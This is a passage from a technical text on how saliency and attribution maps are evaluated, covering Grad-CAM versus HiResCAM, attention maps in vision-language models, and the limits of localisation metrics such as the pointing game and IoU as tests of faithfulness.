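The conclusion that guided backpropagation does not depend on the network may be too strong. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the correct map may be similar for a trained network and a random one. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network's output can depend only on the digit. A map that falls on the digit may therefore be correct for both networks.

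They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should depend on different things than a random network does. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether a digit was complete. The guided backpropagation maps of this network looked clearly different from those of a random network.

In another task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. One came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five irrelevant classes. After training, the network was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but marked both photographs for a random one.

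These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but they rest on a visual comparison of example maps, so they don't show how often this happens. The objection is stronger for digits than for ordinary photographs, where there is no particular reason for a random network to depend more on the bird than on the branch. It also doesn't explain why the maps of VGG-16 were nearly the same for every class.

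Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation has to depend on the model. More broadly, they argue that the randomisation test is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods passed once the task was suitable. A method that produced random noise would also pass, because its map would be different each time.

Researchers still test new methods by randomising a model's weights and checking whether its maps change. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies this test to HiT, a transformer designed to show how each patch contributes to the prediction. HiT's maps changed a great deal, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

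### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM in four cells

Grad-CAM passes both randomisation tests, but it can highlight a region that contributed nothing to the score.

Both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM start from the gradient of the class score $s_c$ with respect to each value in the last feature maps. $N$ is again the number of grid cells, and $f_k(x,y)$ has the same meaning as in the formula for CAM. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid to get one weight for each feature map, and uses that weight at every position:

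$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad M_c^{\text{Grad-CAM}}(x,y) = \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, f_k(x,y).$$

HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

$$M_c^{\text{HiResCAM}}(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y).$$

Suppose a network has a single feature map with four cells, and the class score is a weighted sum of their values. The gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. The object is in cells 1 and 2.

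| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | yes | yes | no | no |
| Activation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to the score | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score is 4. Half of it comes from cell 2, on the object, and half from cell 4, in the background. HiResCAM shows these contributions exactly. Grad-CAM applies the average weight of 0.5 to every cell, so its map peaks on cell 1, which contributed nothing to the score.

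Grad-CAM is nevertheless the better map for finding the object. It has 75% of its mass on the object, compared with 50% for HiResCAM. Its highest value is also on the object, while HiResCAM's highest value occurs on both the object and the background.

HiResCAM does better on the deletion test, which removes regions in the map's order of importance. Here, a cell is removed by setting its activation to 0. The last column gives the area under the curve, drawn with straight lines between the points, as a fraction of its maximum.

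| Cells removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Grad-CAM's order | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Score, HiResCAM's order | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Lower is better. Grad-CAM wastes its first step on cell 1, and the score doesn't move.

Averaging the weights can also make a cell that lowers the class score appear to raise it. Suppose a feature map has two cells, with activations of 1 and 2 and weights of 3 and −1. They contribute 3 and −2 to the score. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM assigns them values of 1 and 2, and the map peaks on the cell that lowered the score. If the weights were 1 and −1, their average would be 0 and the map would be blank.

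None of these errors can occur when all the cells of a feature map share the same weight, because the average then equals each cell's weight. Networks built for CAM meet this condition, and Draelos and Carin note that these include ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets in their usual form. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map as HiResCAM when applied to the last feature maps of a standard ResNet. The errors can occur in networks that weight each position separately, such as VGG-16.

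### Bigger, rounder and less accurate

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, which they had to modify so that the methods could produce different maps. They removed the step that averages each feature map and connected the grid cells directly to the class scores.

Grad-CAM's average IoU on PASCAL VOC 2012 was slightly higher than HiResCAM's, mostly because of the ResNet. On that network, Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%, with Grad-CAM scoring higher for 13 of the 20 classes and HiResCAM for five. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM scored higher for only 11 classes, and HiResCAM was clearly better for birds, at 31.4% to 25.4%. Grad-CAM's advantage in finding objects is therefore small and depends on the network and the class.

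The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM enlarges the highlighted area and tested this with online workers. They randomly chose 250 image-class pairs and showed the ResNet's two maps for each pair side by side, without naming the methods. For each pair, five workers said which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object, giving 3,750 answers from 42 people.

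Grad-CAM got more votes than HiResCAM for being smoother in all 20 classes, for having a bigger highlight in 16 and for being more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, 80% of the answers named Grad-CAM's map as the more focused and 13% named HiResCAM's. One exception was potted plants, for which workers judged HiResCAM's highlight the bigger one by 68% to 22%.

HiResCAM is exact on these networks, so Grad-CAM was less accurate wherever the two differed. People still thought Grad-CAM's maps were more focused on the object. A developer who chose an explanation method by looking at examples would probably choose Grad-CAM and conclude that the network relied on the objects more than it did. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture.

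The error can also make a network look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall.

One experiment in the HiResCAM paper is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. It measured the distance between each map and the "ground truth" locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class on both networks, while Grad-CAM's average distances ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. But the ground truth was each cell's contribution to the score, which is also how HiResCAM defines its map, so its distance had to be 0. The experiment measures how far Grad-CAM differs from HiResCAM, and the case for HiResCAM's accuracy rests on the mathematical proof.

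### What HiResCAM's guarantee covers

The proof applies only if a single linear layer turns the last feature maps into class scores. If the network has several layers after the feature maps, the score is not a simple sum of the cells' contributions. Draelos and Carin say that neither method has a guarantee in that case. They know of no gradient-based method that reliably distinguishes between classes and has such a guarantee for every network.

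The guarantee also applies to grid cells, not to the pixels a user wants to know about. Since a cell in a deep network responds to a large area of the image, a cell over a boat may have a high value because of the water around the boat. HiResCAM would be correct to highlight that cell, but a user who sees the highlight on the boat would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the boat.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) tests both methods under these conditions. The researchers trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet, but permanently cut the connections from the bottom 9 rows of its 14-by-14 grid to the layers that compute the class scores. The other 5 rows still respond to a large part of the image, so only the bottom 24% of the pixels have no effect on the output. The network still performed reasonably well, with the correct class among its five highest-scoring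 classes for 87.0% of the test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network with nothing cut.

The researchers then made 200 pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the strip that the network couldn't use. Half were composites of two photographs, and an image generator produced the rest. They measured how much of each map fell in the unused strip:

$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{\text{sum of squared values in the strip}}}{\sqrt{\text{sum of squared values in the whole map}}}.$$

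A correct explanation scores 0. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49, because the strip makes up 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

| Method | Composites | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
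| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

HiResCAM was the only method that left the strip blank. Most of the others calculate their weights differently from Grad-CAM but, like Grad-CAM, they use one weight for each feature map. If a feature map is active on both animals and the upper animal gives it a positive weight, the lower animal gets a positive value too. The researchers also proved that in a simple, untrained network with random weights and enough filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image activates the filters, even in a region cut off from the output.

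HiResCAM avoided this error but made the opposite one. It assigns zero to every grid cell whose connections the researchers had cut, so its enlarged maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image is irrelevant to the output, and the other 37% can influence the score through cells higher up. A blank area in the map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored those pixels. The proof doesn't apply to this network, which has three layers after its feature maps. HiResCAM avoided the strip because the gradient is exactly zero wherever the connections are missing.

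### Right place, wrong answer

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, give people another kind of heat map to misread. Such a model divides the image into patches. As it writes its answer, it repeatedly combines information from the patches, and it gives each patch an attention weight that determines how much the patch counts. Plotting these weights over the image gives an attention map. But the result also depends on the information taken from each patch, which researchers call its value:

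$$\text{result} = \sum_j m_j v_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the attention weight of patch $j$ and $v_j$ is its value. In a real model, each value is a long list of numbers, but a single number is enough to show the problem. Suppose a patch showing a tumour has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0, and a patch elsewhere has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5. The attention map peaks on the tumour, but the whole result of 1 comes from the other patch. This is the same kind of error that Grad-CAM makes on cell 1.

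In *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues studied four models from 2023 on questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a street sign. For each question, they compared the attention inside a box around the relevant text with the average for boxes of the same size across the image. In most layers of all four models, attention inside the correct box was well above average. It was about as strong when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

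Many of the models' errors came from text that was too small to read. When the text took up less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5 was right 39% of the time. This rose to 70% when Zhang and colleagues also gave it an enlarged crop of the text. An attention map that highlights the street sign would therefore be a good way to find the sign, but it wouldn't show that the model had read it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same pattern in newer models. They used questions about images in which people had marked the part containing the answer. The deeper layers attended much more to the marked part than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one case, the model gave the wrong product name, probably because that name often appeared alongside the brand in its training text.

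Liu and colleagues then used attention to find evidence in the images. With about 100 annotated examples, they identified the layers whose attention best matched human-drawn boxes, and they darkened everything outside the area those layers highlighted. This raised exact-match accuracy by 5.7 points on average across eight models. Since darkening the rest of the image changed some answers, that area had probably influenced them, although the attention map gave it little weight. Because the researchers chose the layers by comparing them with human-drawn boxes, the maps' agreement with such boxes is little evidence of what produced an answer.

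Sometimes a model's answer comes from patterns learned in training rather than from the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details in pictures of three-legged animals and altered car logos but still gave wrong counts. In the visual puzzles of *Mind's Eye* (2026), models that chose a wrong option attended about equally to that option and the correct one. A user couldn't have worked out from a map of that attention which option the model chose or why.

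Even when the task is to locate something, a model's attention can favour a different region from the one in its answer. *ConFoThinking* (2026) found that when models gave the wrong coordinates for a region, attention in some layers still favoured the correct region but drifted in the later layers, where the model produces the coordinates. The earlier attention map would have located the region better than the model's box, but it doesn't explain why the model gave that box.

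Attention does affect answers, though. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reduced the attention weights on the relevant part of the image, left the rest of the model unchanged, and found that accuracy clearly fell. A model needs some access to the right region, but that access doesn't guarantee that it gets the right information.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, directly compared the effects of attention weights and values. They used pairs of medical scans of the same patient, one with a contrast agent that makes lesions easier to see and one without. The attention maps for the two scans were often very similar, even when the model was wrong about the plain scan and right about the enhanced one. For liver scans where this happened, the researchers copied either the attention weights or the values from one scan to the other and asked the model the question again.

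| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Qwen3-VL | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scan with the enhanced scan's attention weights | +22.4 | +34.8 |
| Plain scan with the enhanced scan's values | +37.6 | +57.8 |
| Enhanced scan with the plain scan's attention weights | −8.0 | −12.3 |
| Enhanced scan with the plain scan's values | −24.9 | −32.1 |

The values had a larger effect in every comparison, but the attention weights clearly mattered too. The size of each change is hard to interpret on its own because the researchers had selected questions that the models got wrong on the plain scan and right on the enhanced one. Almost any disturbance would therefore raise accuracy on the plain scan and lower it on the enhanced one. The difference between the two kinds of swap is more informative. It suggests that much of the difference between wrong and right answers was in the values, which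 an attention map doesn't show.

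## Ranking explanation methods by how well they find objects

When researchers propose a new explanation method, they often show that its maps fall on the object more than those of older methods do. They then conclude that the new method explains the network better. They rarely spell out the argument behind this conclusion, but it has three steps:

1. The network relied on the object and on nothing else.
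2. A faithful map would therefore fall on the object.
3. So the method whose maps fall on the object most is the most faithful.

Ranking explanation methods by how well they find objects is attractive because many photographs already come with outlines of their objects, whereas nobody can outline what a network used. But researchers usually don't check whether the network relied only on the object. Even when it did, the method that finds the object best doesn't necessarily explain the prediction best.

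### When the network used something else

Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never use IoU with an object's outline to measure whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, an accurate map highlights the tracks and has a low IoU with the train. A researcher who trusts the score will then blame the explanation method for the network's reliance on the tracks. Draelos and Carin make the same objection to studies that ask people how well a map matches the object, because these people are in effect estimating the IoU by eye.

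Suppose a network uses the tracks in 20 of 100 photographs of trains, and the train in the other 80. A perfectly faithful method gets 80 hits in the pointing game. A method that always marks the train gets 100, and the 20 extra hits come from the photographs in which it is wrong about what the network used. The ranking is therefore least reliable for networks that use the wrong evidence, which are the ones people most want to identify with explanations.

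Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, give a similar warning about measures based on object masks. They introduced D-RISE, which extends RISE to object detectors by recording how much the detector's boxes and classes change. Its maps often marked regions outside the object. For sinks, the average map had high values above the sink, where the tap usually is, although the dataset's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink.

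They still used the pointing game to evaluate D-RISE, alongside the deletion and insertion tests. These are their results for the detector YOLOv3:

| Method | Pointing game with masks | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| Plain gradients | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |

All three tests rank the methods in the same order. This is plausible for a detector, whose output probably depends heavily on the object's pixels. But the gaps between methods differ greatly from test to test. D-RISE is far ahead of plain gradients in the pointing game and only just ahead in the deletion test.

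The 2025 survey by Wan and colleagues treats measures of how well a map finds objects as equivalent to measures of fidelity. It lists the pointing game, IoU and relevance mass accuracy (mass share) as measures of fidelity, which it defines as how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. But all of these measures compare a map with a supplied region. They measure fidelity if the region marks evidence that the network is known to have used, but if it marks the object, they measure how well the map finds the object. When Wan and colleagues compared methods on bird photographs in the survey, they measured fidelity with a deletion test instead.

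### When the network did use only the object

In this example, a photograph is divided into eight regions, with a bird in regions 1 to 4. The network used only region 1, which contains the bird's head, so it relied only on the bird. The table compares four maps, each of which gives equal values to the regions it marks.

| Map | Regions marked | Share of the map on the evidence | Mass share on the bird | IoU with the bird |
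|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Whole bird | 1 to 4 | 25% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Tail | 4 | 0% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Head and a branch | 1 and 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |

Only the map of the head is correct. The map of the whole bird gets the highest IoU, because covering parts of the object that the network ignored raises the score. Mass share doesn't have this fault, but it gives a perfect score to both the map of the head and the map of the tail, even though the tail contains no evidence. The map that covers the head and the branch scores lowest on both measures, although half of it is right.

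If researchers know that the network used only the object, they can conclude that a map is wrong where it marks the background, but not that it is right where it marks the object. A blob drawn in the centre of every picture would often fall on the object too, even though it is drawn without using the network.

In Draelos and Carin's own results, Grad-CAM has a higher average IoU than HiResCAM, although only HiResCAM describes their two networks exactly. Which method scores higher also varies by class. These reversals can't be due to changes in HiResCAM's faithfulness, because the proof that it is exact applies equally to every class.

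They conclude that the only way to know whether a method is faithful to a type of network is to prove it. This is a reasonable standard for showing that a method works, since success on some images doesn't guarantee success on others. But one map that marks a region with no connection to the output is enough to show that a method fails.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks. The newer networks are either vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information between them, or hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with pixel masks and explained the class each network predicted.

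For the pointing game, Nishankar and colleagues drew the tightest box around each mask. These boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a point chosen at random scored 0.61. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run on it scored at least 0.92. Nishankar and colleagues explain that any compact map with its peak near the centre scores a hit on nearly every image. They therefore also measured the share of each map's mass inside the exact masks for six of the methods. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure.

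The table shows both scores for Grad-CAM and for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies when noise is added to the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, mass share | VarGrad, pointing game | VarGrad, mass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
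| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

On three networks, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box every time, but only 51% to 60% of the map's mass was on the object. No method put more than 60% on the object on any network. Even as a test of finding objects, the pointing game with boxes greatly overstates how good these maps are.

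The best method also depends on the network. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing game score on each network and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than a random point. The researchers attribute this to the network's form of attention, which lets every cell of the final grid receive information from the whole image. If they are right, Grad-CAM might still identify the grid cells that raised the score, but a cell's position would not indicate which pixels its information came from.

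The faithfulness results are much less clear. One measure, faithfulness correlation, tests whether changing small sets of input values affects the output more when those values have more weight in the map. Average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and networks, and a statistical test found no evidence of a consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57).

The methods may still differ in faithfulness. Each change affected less than half a percent of the image, and the researchers made only 20 changes per image. They also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so evidence against a class counted the same as evidence for it. Some of the differences on a single network may be real, because an average over 1,000 images varies much less than the score for one image, but the order of the methods isn't consistent across networks.

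A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, also works by changing the input and recording the output. It separated the methods somewhat better, but its result was no longer significant after correcting for testing five measures (p = 0.055). The table compares it with the pointing game on two networks.

| Method | ResNet-50, pointing game | ResNet-50, faithfulness estimate | MaxViT-S, pointing game | MaxViT-S, faithfulness estimate |
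|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.229 | 1.00 | −0.093 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.107 | 0.70 | −0.328 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.170 | 0.70 | 0.065 |
| Plain gradients | 0.82 | 0.138 | 0.58 | 0.307 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the highest faithfulness estimate and tied for the best pointing score. On MaxViT-S, it had a perfect pointing score but a negative faithfulness estimate. Plain gradients pointed to objects less accurately than a random point on that network, but had the highest faithfulness estimate. Because the estimates are so unstable, these results are weak evidence that plain gradients are more faithful than Grad-CAM on MaxViT-S, but better evidence that a high pointing score can't replace a test of faithfulness.

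The paper itself substitutes pointing score for faithfulness in one chart, which plots each method's running time against its pointing score under the caption "Cost buys no fidelity". Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and SmoothGrad about 0.02 seconds, and the slow methods were no better at pointing to objects. The chart does not show whether they were more faithful, and the paper's faithfulness measures could not settle that either.

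Nishankar and colleagues suggest relying less on faithfulness correlation and more on alternatives that include localisation with a known ground truth. Localisation would help only if the ground truth marks what the network used, and even a precise object mask doesn't do that.

### Tuning one method for two goals

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows how the two goals can conflict within a single family of methods. It describes a form of layer-wise relevance propagation whose adjustable settings include a temperature, which controls how strongly the method concentrates on the dominant paths through the network. The map is sharp and covers few patches at a low temperature, but spreads into the surroundings at a high one.

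The researchers chose settings on a small set of photographs and tested them on 565 others, using the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They measured mass share inside the object masks, and they measured faithfulness with pixel flipping, a form of deletion test. The figures below are for the first 20% of pixel-flipping steps.

| Method | Mass share (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
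|---|---|---|
| New method, tuned to find objects | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| New method, standard settings | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| Plain gradients | 0.411 | 8.08 |

Tuning the method to find objects raised its mass share from 0.509 to 0.711, the best result of any method, but worsened its pixel-flipping score. Tuning it for faithfulness instead improved its pixel-flipping score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP and LRP-γ, two older variants of relevance propagation. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, too, the new method had the highest mass share and older propagation rules did best at pixel flipping.

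AttnLRP did well on both measures and plain gradients did badly on both, but the method with the highest mass share did worse at pixel flipping than its own standard version. The paper acknowledges that agreement with a mask is not the same as faithfulness, and that a sharper map can leave out evidence the network used elsewhere in the image.

In the same experiment, KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, had the highest pointing game score, at 0.961. It gives one value to each superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, so all the pixels in a patch tie for the highest value. The test counted a hit if any pixel of that patch lay on the object. When the researchers instead picked one pixel from the patch at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

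### Grids of photographs

Localisation can test faithfulness if researchers know where the evidence is. One way is to join photographs of, for example, a dog, a boat, a train and a butterfly into a grid and make a map for one class, such as the boat. The correct region is then the whole cell with the boat photograph, so it doesn't matter whether the network used the boat or the water.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) examines this design, known as the grid pointing game. Despite its name, it measures mass share, with the correct cell as the reference region. A map spread evenly over a two-by-two grid scores 0.25.

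The grid is a better test than a single photograph because a map that doesn't depend on the network can't score well on it. An edge detector outlines all four subjects, whichever class it is meant to explain, so its average score over many grids would be about 0.25.

Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. But other cells can still affect the score for a class. In one of their grids, the top-left and bottom-right cells showed dogs of different breeds. The network classified each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid, the features of the bottom-right dog influenced the score for the top-left dog's breed. An occlusion map marked both dogs. The grid score would penalise this map for marking the bottom-right dog, even though that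 dog affected the output.

### Cutting the connections between cells

To remove this doubt, Rao and colleagues changed the network so that the score for the top-left cell has no connection to any pixel outside that cell. Their design, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own final layer for computing class scores.

DiFull ensures that the other cells cannot affect the network's output. Covering them with grey does not ensure this, because a network can still respond to a grey patch's shape and position. With DiFull, any value that the map gives to another cell is therefore an error.

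Rao and colleagues also used DiFull for a harder test, with photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. A method that marks everything resembling the class will mark both, although only one is connected to the score. In an example with two butterflies, Grad-CAM wrongly marked the one in the bottom-right cell. Grad-CAM uses one weight for a whole feature map, so if the map responds to butterflies, both can be marked. If the bottom-right cell had contained a boat that didn't activate this feature map, the error might not have appeared.

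Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a network with separate final layers for each cell is artificial. They therefore also tested DiPart, a less drastic design that keeps the separate final layers but processes the grid as one image, so pixels just across a cell's border can affect its score. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), reports that the change made little visible difference on VGG11, where the maps extended only slightly beyond the top-left cell.

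Both designs test only whether a map stays inside the right cell. A map that marks the boat when the network used the water in the same cell still gets a perfect score. The tests can therefore prove that a method is wrong, but not that it marks the right part of the photograph.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues also found that many comparisons between methods are unfair. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last feature maps, so it explains only the final step from those maps to the class score. They usually apply gradient methods to the pixels, so those methods have to explain the whole network, which is much harder. The last feature maps also respond to whole objects and parts of objects, so attribution maps made from them would tend to fall on objects anyway.

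Researchers can also apply a gradient method to the last feature maps by treating the earlier layers as fixed preprocessing. Rao and colleagues tested methods at the input, a middle layer and the last layer, with 2,000 maps per method in each design. When they compared methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them practically disappeared. Part of Grad-CAM's reputation for good localisation may therefore come from the layer where people apply it. Nishankar and colleagues' comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer, because it applies Grad-CAM to late feature maps and gradient methods to the pixels.

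A method's rank also depends on its settings. Smoothing the maps from integrated gradients made them much better at localisation, though the benefit varied by network. Layer-wise relevance propagation could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules.

Comparing methods on a few example maps can also be misleading. Because the correct cell is always in the same position, Rao and colleagues could sort all of a method's maps by score, divide them into groups from best to worst, and average the maps in each group. They found that most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of images but differed considerably in their best and worst cases.

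### Tasks that require a known region

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and design a task that requires information from a particular region of the image. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark for testing explanations, does this with questions about computer-generated scenes.

For example, a network might have to answer "What colour is the sphere?" about a scene with a sphere, a cube and a cylinder, each in a colour chosen at random from eight. Without seeing the sphere, it would be right one time in eight, so if it is right 99% of the time, it must be using the sphere. But it also has to work out which object is the sphere, and it may do so partly by ruling out the cube and the cylinder. A map that marks the cube is therefore not necessarily wrong.

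A different kind of check uses objects pasted into photographs of scenes. A researcher can paste dogs and cars into kitchens and forests, then use the same pictures to train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. If dogs and cars are equally common in both scenes, they don't help the second network name the scene, so its maps should mark them less than the first network's maps do. A method that always marks the pasted object fails this check, even if it outlines the object accurately.

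Requiring the scene network's maps to leave the dog blank would be too strict. The dog carries no information about the scene, but it may affect the score by covering part of the kitchen. Comparing the two networks avoids this problem because it requires only that their maps differ.

### Planting a cue doesn't make it the only cue

A third option is to add an artificial cue to the training images and check whether the maps mark it. In the D-RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign, and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. When they then moved the dot far enough from a hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE's map marked the dot as the cause. When they moved the dot inside the hydrant's box, the detector drew a narrower box.

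Moving the dot showed that the detector used the dot, but not that it had stopped using the hydrant. On ordinary images without dots, the detector's average precision fell by only 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, relative to its previous level, so it could evidently still recognise most of them. A map that marked both the hydrant and the dot could therefore have been correct. A researcher who scored maps only by how much fell on the dot would be making the same unchecked assumption as one who scored them by the object, that the network relied on nothing else.

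The small drop also doesn't prove that the hydrant mattered when the dot was present. The detector may have relied on the dot when there was one and on the hydrant otherwise, like the model that needs only one of two identical dogs.

Changing the labels makes the guarantee stronger. Suppose researchers assign each photograph to class A or class B by tossing a coin, then add a red dot to the photographs in class A and a blue dot to those in class B. The original content of a new photograph is now useless for predicting its label. If a network uses the dot in a share $p$ of new photographs and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

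$$p + \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 95% means that $p$ is 0.9, so the dot must have decided the answer in about nine out of ten photographs. (Both classes need a dot. If only class A had one, the evidence for class B would be the absence of a dot, and there would be no particular region to mark.)

Even then, other regions can affect the score without affecting the answer. If the dot adds 10 points to the correct class's score and the sky adds 1, the network is always right because of the dot, but the score depends slightly on the sky, so a map that gives the sky a tenth of the dot's value would be correct. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that a map should mark the dot, and weaker evidence that it should mark nothing else. Of the designs described here, only cutting the connections rules out any influence from other regions.

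Researchers can also measure what the network learned instead of guessing. This is easier with computer-generated images, such as those in FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset for analysing explanations part by part. A computer can draw the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch. If the training images included birds with missing parts, the new picture isn't unusual for the network. Suppose the score drops by 6 without the beak, by 2 without the wings and by 0 without the tail. A map meant to show the effect of removing each part should then rank the beak first and the tail last, whatever the researchers expected the network to use. If two parts can replace each other, like the two identical dogs, the researchers would also need to draw the bird with both missing.

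## Judging or training a model by whether its maps fall on the object

A company that has built a classifier to recognise trains may want to check that it responds to the trains and not to the tracks. Developers often do this by making heat maps for some test photographs and seeing whether the maps fall on the trains. If they do, the developers conclude that the model bases its answers on the trains. Some researchers also train models so that their maps fall on the object.

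### When overlap is evidence about the model

Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a test of an explanation method, but they accept it as a test of a model if the method has been proven faithful for that type of network, as HiResCAM has for networks that end in a single linear layer. For example, if HiResCAM's maps for trains overlap little with the trains in the images, Draelos and Carin conclude that the network tends to use the background or related objects.

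The overlap between a map and an object can be measured with IoU, but the share of the map's mass that falls inside the object is a better measure for checking whether the network relies on the object. A network that uses only the locomotive has a low IoU with the train, even though its map falls entirely on the train.

If a method is unproven, a map that falls on the train can mean either that the network used the train or that the method tends to mark objects regardless of what the network used. Suppose half of the company's candidate networks use the trains and half use the tracks. The last column of the table then gives the chance that a network uses the trains if its map falls on the train.

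| Method | Maps on the train when the network uses the train | Maps on the train when the network uses the tracks | Chance that the network uses the trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Biased towards objects | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Edge detector | 90% | 90% | 50% |

With the edge detector's maps, the chance stays at 50%. For most methods, nobody knows the figure in the third column, so a developer can't tell whether a map falls on the object because the model is good or because the method would produce such a map for a bad model too.

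The choice of method can also change which of two models looks better. On photographs of cars, Draelos and Carin's Grad-CAM maps had an average IoU of 34.1% for the ResNet and 30.1% for the DenseNet, so the ResNet seems to rely more on the cars. HiResCAM, which is exact on both networks, gave 27.8% for each. On photographs of people, Grad-CAM gave almost the same figure for both networks (29.4% and 29.9%), while HiResCAM gave 23.5% for the ResNet and 28.4% for the DenseNet.

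Even an exact map only describes the image it was made for. Suppose a network adds 2 points to its "train" score when an image contains a train and 5 when it contains a certain watermark. In a photograph of a train without the watermark, all the evidence comes from the train, so an exact map falls entirely on it. Yet the network might still classify any picture with the watermark as "train". To discover this from maps, developers need images that contain the watermark, and they may not know that the watermark matters.

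### A source tag on the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind when they compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007. Both classifiers recognised horses well. The maps for the neural network fell on the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier fell mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed this pattern in the dataset's 9,963 images.

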